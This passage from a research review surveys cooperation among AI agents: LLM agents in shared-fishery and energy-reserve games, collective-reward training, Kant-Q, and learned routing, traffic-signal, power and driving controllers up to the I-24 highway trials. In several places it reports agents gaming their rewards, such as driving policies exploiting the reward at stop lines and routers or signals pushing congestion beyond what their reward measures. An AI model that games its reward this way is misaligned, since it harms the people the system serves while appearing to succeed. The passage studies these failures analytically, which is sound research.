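Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, modified the GovSim fishery so that each agent needs 7 units of fish a month to survive. An agent that falls short after using up its savings is permanently removed. The five agents need 35 of the 50 units that a full lake can supply. Across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, groups lasted all 12 months without any agent starving in 52.5% of runs. This rose to 75.0% when agents could write laws as short programs and vote on them, though the difference is not significant after correction for multiple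 comparisons (p = 0.21).

Groups did far worse when there were no surplus fish. In one version, the lake's capacity declined, so total supply over the whole period exactly matched what the agents needed. They had to save fish early to get through the later months, and only 5% of groups succeeded, with or without laws. In a harsher version, where the lake eventually supplied 28 units a month, no groups succeeded without laws and 2.5% succeeded with them. That result is weak evidence about greed, because restraint alone could not have fed everyone.

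In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) found that elected leadership increased survival time by 128.6% in another variant of GovSim. In this variant, the stock multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3 instead of always doubling. The safe catch from a full lake could therefore be anything from nothing to two thirds of the fish, and the agents had to choose how much to catch without knowing the factor. Leaders also saw everyone's true catches and reported on them, so better information may account for some of the gain.

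### Why large groups do worse

GovSim's five agents can talk to one another, but users' AI assistants may share a resource with hundreds of others and have no way to negotiate. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of that size in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies as code. Half the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group and half for a selfish one. In the common-pool game, each player takes either a modest share of the stock or twice as much.

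Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of anyone earning more. On a scale from the worst possible total payoff to the best, groups of four ended up at 91% and groups of 64 at 15%.

The rules of the game explain part of this gap. If one player in a group of four takes a double share from a full stock, the next round's stock is 16% lower. In a group of 64, it is only 0.8% lower, so the player keeps nearly all of the gain. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperative players, and such groups earn enough for others to copy them.

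Groups made up only of Claude's or GPT's group-minded strategies managed the resource well at every size, up to 256 players. Gemini's group-minded strategies reached only about 50% in groups of 64, even though its strategies had been the most robust in groups of four.

### A reserve with no stated limit

The fish in GovSim double, so anyone who knows this can work out that half of a full lake must be left unfished. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a resource whose limit is harder to find. Four copies of a model each managed an electricity user that had its own battery and surplus power during the day. At night, each agent could draw on a shared reserve or cut some of its user's demand. The prompt included an instruction to keep the agent's own service running and a warning that heavy use could reduce what the group had later, but it did not include a sustainable level of use. The agents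 could not communicate.

The reserve replenished itself by

$$rS\left(1-\frac{S}{K}\right)$$

where S is the energy in it, K is its capacity (60 kWh at first) and r is the rate of renewal. This amount is greatest when the reserve is half full. Once the agents had used their own energy, they needed 11 kWh a round from the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept that need constant and changed only r. The last column shows how far the reserve fell below half full, averaged over 24 rounds, for GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3.

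| Most the reserve can replenish per round | Need per round | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 11 kWh | 0–0.5% |
| 10.00 kWh | 11 kWh | 13–36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 11 kWh | 39–58% |

At the lowest rate, the agents nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. The group needed 1.83 kWh more per round than the reserve could replace, or 0.46 kWh per agent. Each agent used 10 kWh a night, so a cut of about 5% each would have closed the gap, ignoring wear on the reserve. A separate calculation for a single planner confirmed that the group could have sustained the reserve.

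Self-interest doesn't fully explain the failure either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but would drain it at 90%, much as the models did. The models acted as if they were impatient, but poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve renews itself or a failure to coordinate could produce the same behaviour. More reasoning reduced Gemini's average shortfall from 46% to 10%, but gave no significant improvement for GPT-5.4-mini or Grok 4.3.

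### Avalon-M1 after collective training

These language-model tests all used general-purpose models. Zarov and colleagues tested how training on a collective reward affects behaviour in new games, using the same ten saved versions of Avalon-M1-Mini as in the misconduct scenarios.

In a public-goods game, players decide how many of their tokens to put into a common pot, which grows and then pays out equally to everyone. For example, if eight players share a pot that doubles, each token contributed returns 2 to the group but only 0.25 to the player who gave it. Avalon-M1-Mini's agents contributed 49% of their tokens at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and 51% at step 200. The final contribution was well below the peak and about the same as at step 50.

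Every version gave generously at the start of a game. From step 150 onwards, however, contributions tended to fall as the game went on, and in 71% of runs nobody contributed in the final round, compared with 23% at step 100. The agents may have become better at working out payoffs, since a gift in the last round can't encourage anyone to give later. They may also have simply copied a fall in the others' contributions.

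When players could punish one another, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout training. High contributions under punishment are weak evidence of goodwill, because a large enough fine makes giving the better choice even for a selfish agent. In the example with eight players, withholding a token gains a player 0.75, so the fine only has to exceed that amount.

The stag hunt is a better test of trust. Each of eight players chooses to hunt hare, which always earns 4 tokens, or stag, which earns more but only if at least six players choose it. An agent that expects enough others to choose stag does best by joining them, so it gains nothing by free-riding. The share of players choosing stag fell from 98% to 56% during training. Groups succeeded in an average of 2.97 out of three rounds at step 50 and 1.47 at step 200.

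An agent that doubts the others will choose stag has reason to be cautious. If it expects each of the other seven to choose stag with a probability of 56%, it has a 34% chance of finding the five partners it needs, so stag would have to yield about 12 tokens when it succeeds to beat a guaranteed 4. If all eight agents chose independently at that rate, at least six would choose stag in 24% of rounds. The actual figure was 49%, probably because some groups kept coordinating while others gave up.

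The fishery gave the most encouraging result. The lake never collapsed, and at every stage of training the agents asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota, with the version from step 200 asking for the most. But Zarov and colleagues had given them that quota, so the result shows that they would follow a limit without testing whether they could find one. Even a 6% excess matters, because under GovSim's rules a group that took 1.06 times the current quota every month would leave the lake only half full by the twelfth month.

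Two further games gave mixed results. In one, agents could spend tokens on hurting a rival team. The share they spent this way fell from 56% at step 50 to 10–12% by the end, but they never put more than 1% into a fund that would have helped both teams. In the other, two of eight crew members had to leave and die so that the air would last for the rest. Enough left in every run up to step 190. At step 200, the crew failed in 2 of 30 runs. In those runs, it drew lots, but most of those chosen declined to go and nobody took their place.

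### Did the shared reward cause the decline?

The agents' written reasoning doesn't support the idea that training made them selfish. In the stag hunt, 30% of agents used openly self-interested language at step 50 and 18–25% did near the end, which is not a significant change. The share that mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% to at least 96%. Written reasoning may not reveal everything behind a choice, but the fall in spending against the rival team also counts against a general turn to selfishness.

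Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation became more conditional. It persisted when the rules enforced it or when it benefited the agents within the game, and declined when it depended on trust. This conclusion fits the training, in which agents never had to decide whether to trust players with separate rewards, but it doesn't explain why contributions to the public good rose so much before they fell.

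Longer deliberation may also be a cause. Each agent in the stag hunt wrote about 700 words of reasoning at step 50 and about 1,100 later, and may have used the extra words to think of more ways the hunt could fail. A model trained alone on hard tasks might change in the same way, but the stag hunt, like the misconduct scenarios, included no such model for comparison.

Chance could also have played a part, because the training reward never depended on these games and behaviour in them could drift. The statistical tests show that the saved versions differed from one another, but all of them came from one training run, and a second run might drift in another direction. The first test was at step 50, so the results don't show how the model behaved before reinforcement learning.

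### Kant-Q: one catch for everyone

Training directly on the fishery avoids the problem of transfer. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) does this with an algorithm built on the question "What if everyone did the same?" Language models had already done significantly better in GovSim with a prompt based on a similar idea. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the prompt warns each agent that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a certain amount. But the prompt also states that amount, so the improvement may have come from the moral idea, the number or both.

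Kant-Q's agents don't receive the number. Each agent i keeps a table of values Qᵢ(s, a), which estimate what it would earn if the stock were s and every agent took the catch a. After each month it learns its own reward r, the new stock s′ and whether all the agents made the same choice. It updates the table only if they did:

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')\Big]$$

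where α is the step size and γ makes later catches count for less. Other agents can no longer distort the estimate, because it covers only months in which they all did the same thing. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that all the tables converge to the same values. They also prove that acting on those values gives the best policy that every agent could follow at once.

The difficulty is getting all the agents to try the same catch. With eight possible catches and five agents that each explore at random half the time, all five try a particular catch that none of them currently prefers about once in a million visits. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore gave the agents a common random seed, so that during training they all tried the same catch every month. After a million steps, each agent acted on its own learned table for a 12-month test. In the table below, the exploration rate is the share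 of training choices made at random.

| What the agents learned from | Months survived, 5 agents | Tons per agent, 5 agents | Months survived, 200 agents | Tons per agent, 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, common seed | 12 | 120 | 12 | 120 |
| Kant-Q, separate exploration | 5.4 | 50 | 1 | 20 |
| Own catch | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Team's average catch, 50% exploration | 12 | 2 | 5.4 | 48 |
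| Team's average catch, 10% exploration | 12 | 113 | 1 | 20 |

With a common seed, Kant-Q found the ideal catch from a full lake, 10 tons per agent, with both 5 and 200 agents. The ideal catch per agent is the same in both cases because the lake's capacity grows with the number of agents.

Five agents trained on a shared reward, the team's average catch, came close to the ideal with 10% exploration. But they split the fish unequally, because the reward depends only on the total. With 50% exploration, the lake survived only because the agents hardly fished, so the survival rate alone would make this look like a success. They probably fished so little because a random choice averages 21 tons, so five agents exploring half the time take about 53 tons a month between them, already more than the lake can sustain. The best they can do the rest of the time is take nothing, and this behaviour continued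 after exploration stopped.

With 200 agents, the shared reward failed at both exploration rates. Each agent's catch made up only 0.5% of the average, so the agent could barely detect its own effect on the reward, as in the picking game with 100 teammates.

Kant-Q therefore shows that agents can find a sustainable catch without being told what it is, if they can practise on the same resource a million times and restart after every collapse. It doesn't show that they would restrain themselves in a different game, because each new resource needs a new table.

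Kant-Q also requires all the agents to have the same choices, see the same stock and value each common outcome equally. If one boat needs twice as much fish as another, "everyone takes 10 tons" may no longer be the right plan, and Kant-Q can't represent an unequal one. Every agent must also use the method. If one agent always overfishes, the others never see a month in which everyone chose a smaller catch, so they learn nothing about smaller catches and rely on the random values they started with. Kant-Q has no way to detect or punish such an agent. It suits a fleet of identical agents with one owner much better than a lake shared by agents from different developers.

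## Tests in traffic, power and communication networks

Roads, power lines and network links, like GovSim's lake, have a limited capacity that many users share. Overuse usually causes congestion rather than permanent collapse. One operator often runs all the controllers and can choose their rewards, but each controller mainly measures its own part of the network and can often relieve that part by sending load elsewhere.

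Most tests of learned control in these networks have used simulators. The two exceptions were both on the same American highway: a five-day trial of learned cruise control, and a set of jointly trained speed-limit signs that was still running a year after launch.

### Packet routing

Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020), in *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, trained simulated routers to divide data among several paths. The utilisation U of a link is the flow through it divided by its capacity. The routers' goal is to keep the busiest link as far from full as possible, which leaves room for sudden bursts of data. The experiment compared three basic rewards:

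$$\text{global: } 1-\max_{\text{all links}} U \qquad \text{direct: } 1-\max_{\text{router's own links}} U \qquad \text{basin: } 1-\max_{\text{links it can send data over}} U$$

The direct and basin rewards are both local, but the basin reward also covers links further along the router's paths. Mao and colleagues also tried adding a local reward to the global one, with a weight that either stays fixed or fades during training.

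The direct reward fails when a router moves congestion to links that the reward doesn't cover. In the simplest network, router e can send data to c directly or through f. Suppose all links have equal capacity. The link from e to c is 70% full, the link from e to f is 40% full, e's third link is 60% full, and the link from f to c is 80% full. If e moves a tenth of a link's capacity to the route through f, its own busiest link falls to 60%, so its direct reward rises from 0.3 to 0.4. But the link from f to c rises to 90%, so the global reward falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The basin reward falls by the same amount because it also covers that link. Mao and colleagues found that in most of the failed runs with the direct reward, the busiest or least busy link was one of the two beyond f.

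The global reward, by contrast, does not register improvements that leave the busiest link unchanged. If the busiest link is 90% full and a router elsewhere balances two of its own links, from 80% and 40% full to 60% each, the global reward stays at 0.1. A difference reward would not help, since the router has no effect on the busiest link.

Each cell below gives the share of ten runs that converged, followed by the utilisation of the busiest link.

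| Reward | Simple network | Moderate network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 30%, 0.77 | 30%, 0.73 | 10%, 0.80 |
| Direct | 50%, 0.80 | 40%, 0.73 | 30%, 0.75 |
| Basin | 50%, 0.74 | 50%, 0.62 | 20%, 0.70 |
| Global plus direct | 60%, 0.77 | 50%, 0.64 | 50%, 0.72 |
| Global plus basin | 80%, 0.75 | 90%, 0.68 | 30%, 0.73 |
| Global plus fading direct | 70%, 0.70 | 70%, 0.67 | 60%, 0.73 |
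| Global plus fading basin | 90%, 0.73 | 90%, 0.73 | 50%, 0.65 |

Combined rewards generally made training more reliable, but they did not always spread the load best. On the moderate network, using the basin reward by itself gave the lowest utilisation, although only half of those runs converged. Each cell had ten runs, so a difference of 10 percentage points in convergence rate represents a single run.

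Gradually reducing the weight on the local reward brings training back to the real goal, much as Moonshot did with its temporary bonuses. It also causes problems for methods that learn from stored attempts, because the stored rewards use an outdated weight. Mao and colleagues found the results sensitive to how fast the weight fell and how many attempts they stored, so they recommend the fixed mixture. They compared different rewards but did not compare the trained agents with the routing software that network operators already use.

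### Traffic signals

A learned traffic signal usually earns its reward for short queues or low delay on the roads leading into its junction, so it can make the same mistake as router e. Suppose 20 cars are waiting at junction A to drive to junction B, where 30 are already queuing. A green light that lets 10 through cuts A's queue to 10 and raises B's to 40. A's reward improves, although 50 cars are still waiting. If the road between the junctions fills up, the queue can also block cross-traffic at A.

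PressLight, a learned controller from 2019, uses a reward that discourages this. The reward is higher when the number of cars on the roads into a junction is closer to the number on the roads out of it. In the example, the green light would change the difference (cars on the roads in minus cars on the roads out) from −10 to −30, so A would lose reward by sending the cars on.

A better reward doesn't guarantee that a policy will work outside its simulator. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) trained PressLight and a standard deep Q-learning controller under one set of conditions, then tested them in a second simulated environment that represented the real world. The study used ten road networks with 1 to 16 signals, modelled on places in the United States, Germany and China. It changed one condition at a time and tested 18 remedies.

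| What changed | Harm to the original policy | Effect of the remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Signals respond 20 to 60 seconds late | Largest | Predicting the traffic at the moment of the change removed most of the harm |
| Rules forbid some signal changes | Among the smallest | Training on random rules and blocking forbidden choices removed most of it |
| Sensors are noisy, broken or short-sighted | In between, and worst with a short range | Estimating the true reading worked best, but not everywhere |
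| Cars move differently, for example in snow | In between | Most remedies helped on average, but not everywhere |
| The city has different priorities | Always worse than a policy trained on them | One remedy helped and two did more harm than good |

The delay results show that training under realistic conditions is not enough. One controller trained with delayed signals but still chose its action from the current queue, and it recovered little of the performance lost to the delay. The successful controllers predicted what the queue would be when the light changed. They worked even though the real delay was up to three times the 20 seconds they assumed.

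Broken sensors did less harm than other sensor faults, but even the best remedy tended to make the deep Q-learning controller perform worse. An operator would therefore do better to test a remedy on its own network than to install one because it worked elsewhere.

Al Rafi and colleagues kept traffic demand the same in both environments, so their results don't cover a sudden rise in the number of cars. They also measured how much worse each policy did than in its original simulator, which doesn't show whether it would still beat a fixed timetable. A brief search found no street trials of jointly trained traffic signals.

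### Voltage control and electric cars

Electricity networks have to keep voltage within a narrow band around its standard value. Heavy demand pulls the voltage down, and solar panels can push it up. Batteries, solar equipment and car chargers can help correct it. Under a common rule called voltage droop, each device responds in proportion to the voltage it measures locally.

*PowerZooJax* (2026), a simulated benchmark, compared this rule with independent PPO. Every method had no or almost no violations under ordinary limits, so the last column uses tighter limits of 4% either side of the standard voltage.

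| Method | Power lost | Steps per attempt outside the tighter limits |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.2052 MW | 8.73 |
| Voltage droop | 0.2031 MW | 5.97 |
| Independent PPO | 0.1974 MW | 4.91 |

The learned agents cut power losses by 3.8% compared with no control and by 2.8% compared with the simple rule, and they stayed within the tighter limits more often. However, the benchmark only checked the same behaviour against the tighter limits, so it didn't test whether the agents would respond to them.

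Another version of PPO used a Lagrangian method, which treats the safety limit as a constraint and, during training, adjusts the penalty for breaking it. It did worse, with 7.94 steps outside the tighter limits. Violations hardly ever occurred under the ordinary limits, so the penalty may have had little effect on what was learned.

The same idea had better results in *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026), which simulated car-charging stations. Its method combined adjustable penalties with a transformer neural network that used earlier observations. Compared with other multi-agent learning methods, it cut voltage violations by about 45%, energy costs by up to 10.7% and unmet charging demand by up to 35%. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from the penalties, or how the method compares with a conventional controller.

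Agents can also break a limit when the benefit outweighs the penalty. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) instead added a safety layer that corrects any action expected to cause an unsafe voltage. In its simulations, the layer avoided violations, while multi-agent PPO with a penalty still had some small ones. The layer's effectiveness depends on how accurately it predicts the voltage.

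Many devices reacting at once can overload a network even when each choice looks sensible on its own. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) warns that simultaneous charging or discharging at many points can push voltage outside its limits. Suppose a street can supply 300 kW for charging and has 100 cars that each draw 5 kW. If all the cars follow the same policy and start charging at the same low price, they draw 500 kW. If each car independently charges with a probability of one half, they draw 250 kW on average and exceed the limit only about 2% of the time. The agents here need to make different choices, unlike in the picking game, where shared weights helped because every agent needed to make the same one.

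All of these power results come from simulations, and a brief search for field trials found none.

### Driving policies trained by self-play

A self-driving car also shares capacity, since it has to merge and take turns with other road users. In *Robust autonomy emerges from self-play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow, without examples of human driving. According to *SHRED* (2026), a single policy controlled every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist in Gigaflow. The agents therefore trained jointly, but each had its own goal, so the game was mixed-motive and did not test shared reward.

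Gigaflow simplified the world considerably. All its agents, even pedestrians, moved according to the same vehicle model, and *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow's maps were entirely synthetic. The tests were also in simulation and included the CARLA and Waymax benchmarks for comparing driving policies.

A later project used similar ideas to prepare for real traffic in Tartu, Estonia. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that the project's policies, trained only on a map of Tartu, scored lower than Gigaflow's on both benchmarks. They nearly always turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions without collisions in purpose-built tests. But they ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate. Self-play could easily teach this reliance, because every other driver in training is a copy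 that has learned to make room.

More varied training can prevent many collisions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) varied the number of training maps and tested the policies among cars that followed a standard model of human driving. The table shows how often each policy caused a collision.

| Training maps | Self-play only | With 30 minutes of human driving | With 3 hours of human driving |
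|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 33.1% | 37.3% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 16.8% | 21.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | | |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | | |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | | |

When maps were scarce, half an hour of human driving data helped, and so did more than three hours. But going from 100 maps to 1,000 helped more than either amount of human data. Beyond 10,000 maps, the rate of collisions the policy caused stopped falling, though it was still far too high for a real road.

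*SPACeR* (2025) names differences from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using such policies in traffic. A policy that maximises its reward may drive in ways people don't predict, much like the Overcooked agents that expected everyone to go round the kitchen in one direction. *SPACeR* therefore adds a reward for driving in ways that are likely under a model of human behaviour.

### The 100-car highway trial

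Stop-and-go waves form when one driver brakes and the drivers behind brake harder in turn. A car that leaves more room and changes speed gently can absorb some of the wave. Researchers tested this in a large road trial of learned driving, with 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022, but the agents were not jointly trained. The trial lasted five days, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*.

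Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, explain how the system worked. A central planner used live traffic data to suggest a speed for each car. On 97 of the cars, a learned policy then adjusted the speed and gap settings of the ordinary cruise control. Its reward at each moment was

$$r = 1-c_1a^2-c_2(v-v_{\text{plan}})^2-\frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_i-c_4\,\mathbf 1[\text{gap too small or too large}]$$

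where a is the car's acceleration, v its speed and v_plan the suggested speed. E is the fuel used by each of n vehicles, and the constants c set the weights. Training placed one automated car behind a recorded human trajectory and put simulated human drivers behind it. The fuel term covered those drivers as well, so the policy had a reason to smooth traffic for others, just as the basin reward covers links further along a router's path.

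*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as single-agent reinforcement learning. The cars received suggestions from the same planner, but their policies had not learned to cooperate with one another.

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) tested a related policy in simulations of 200 vehicles, eight of them automated. When cars could change lanes, average miles per gallon was 6% to 15% higher than in traffic with only simulated human drivers. In the best case it rose by 15.4%, which means about 13% less fuel per mile, but traffic flow fell by 5% because the automated cars left larger gaps.

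For the trial, Lee and colleagues chose among candidate policies by the same comparison with simulated human drivers. Jang and colleagues report smoother traffic on the road as well as in simulation. A road trial is harder to interpret than a simulation, because nobody can repeat the same morning without the automated cars, and five days leave little chance to average out differences in traffic.

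### Speed limits on Interstate 24

A longer test on the same highway used agents that did train together. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that sets the speed limits on 67 overhead signs along 17 miles of road. It went live on 8 March 2024 and updates every sign every 30 seconds.

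The researchers trained eight agents in a simulator, using multi-agent PPO and shared weights, then used the resulting policy for all 67 speed-limit signs. Each agent has its own reward, which penalises showing a high limit in congestion and rewards slowing drivers gradually before a queue and allowing higher speeds on a clear road. This is therefore evidence that joint training can work in practice, but not that a reward shared by the whole team can work.

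The design also avoids some coordination problems. The signs choose their limits in order, starting with the one furthest along the road, and each takes into account the choice of the sign just ahead of it. A filter removes choices that would lower the limit by more than 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next. Other rules keep limits close to actual speeds, enforce the legal maximum and remove brief rises between two lower limits.

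Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, analysed about 34 million decisions from the first six months. The further rules left 81% of decisions unchanged westbound and 87% eastbound. Excluding signs with a lower legal maximum, which the training had not covered, raises both figures to about 98%. But the eastbound figure fell to 86.5% in rush hour, so the policy needed the most correction when the road was busy.

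Real traffic also differed more from the simulator than it did from day to day. The low rate of corrections suggests that the policy handled this difference, but a sign can meet every rule and still give a poor warning.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compared it with the rule-based system it replaced. Over 15 weekday mornings, they used roadside cameras to check whether drivers about to enter traffic slower than 30 mph had seen a 30 mph limit at the previous sign. The learned system gave this warning in 88.6% of cases and the older one would have done so in 74.4%, with almost equal rates of false warnings. The learned system also reacted to unexpected congestion in under a minute on average, against just over two minutes for the older one.

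The cameras made an important difference to this evaluation. When Zhang and colleagues judged the learned system with the same radar data it used to make decisions, its success rate appeared to be 98.0%. But the radar averages speeds over time and across lanes, so it can miss slow traffic that an individual driver meets.

The effect on crashes is less certain. The table compares the year before and the year after variable limits began in June 2023. "Active" means the signs were showing a reduced limit or, in the earlier year, would have been.

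| Crashes per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Signs active | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 |

Crashes fell by 14% when the signs were active and rose by 12% when they were not. The paper's summary gives a 26% reduction, which matches the sum of these two changes. The total number of crashes barely changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier one, fell from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. The rule-based system ran for most of the second year, so these figures don't isolate the learned agents' contribution.
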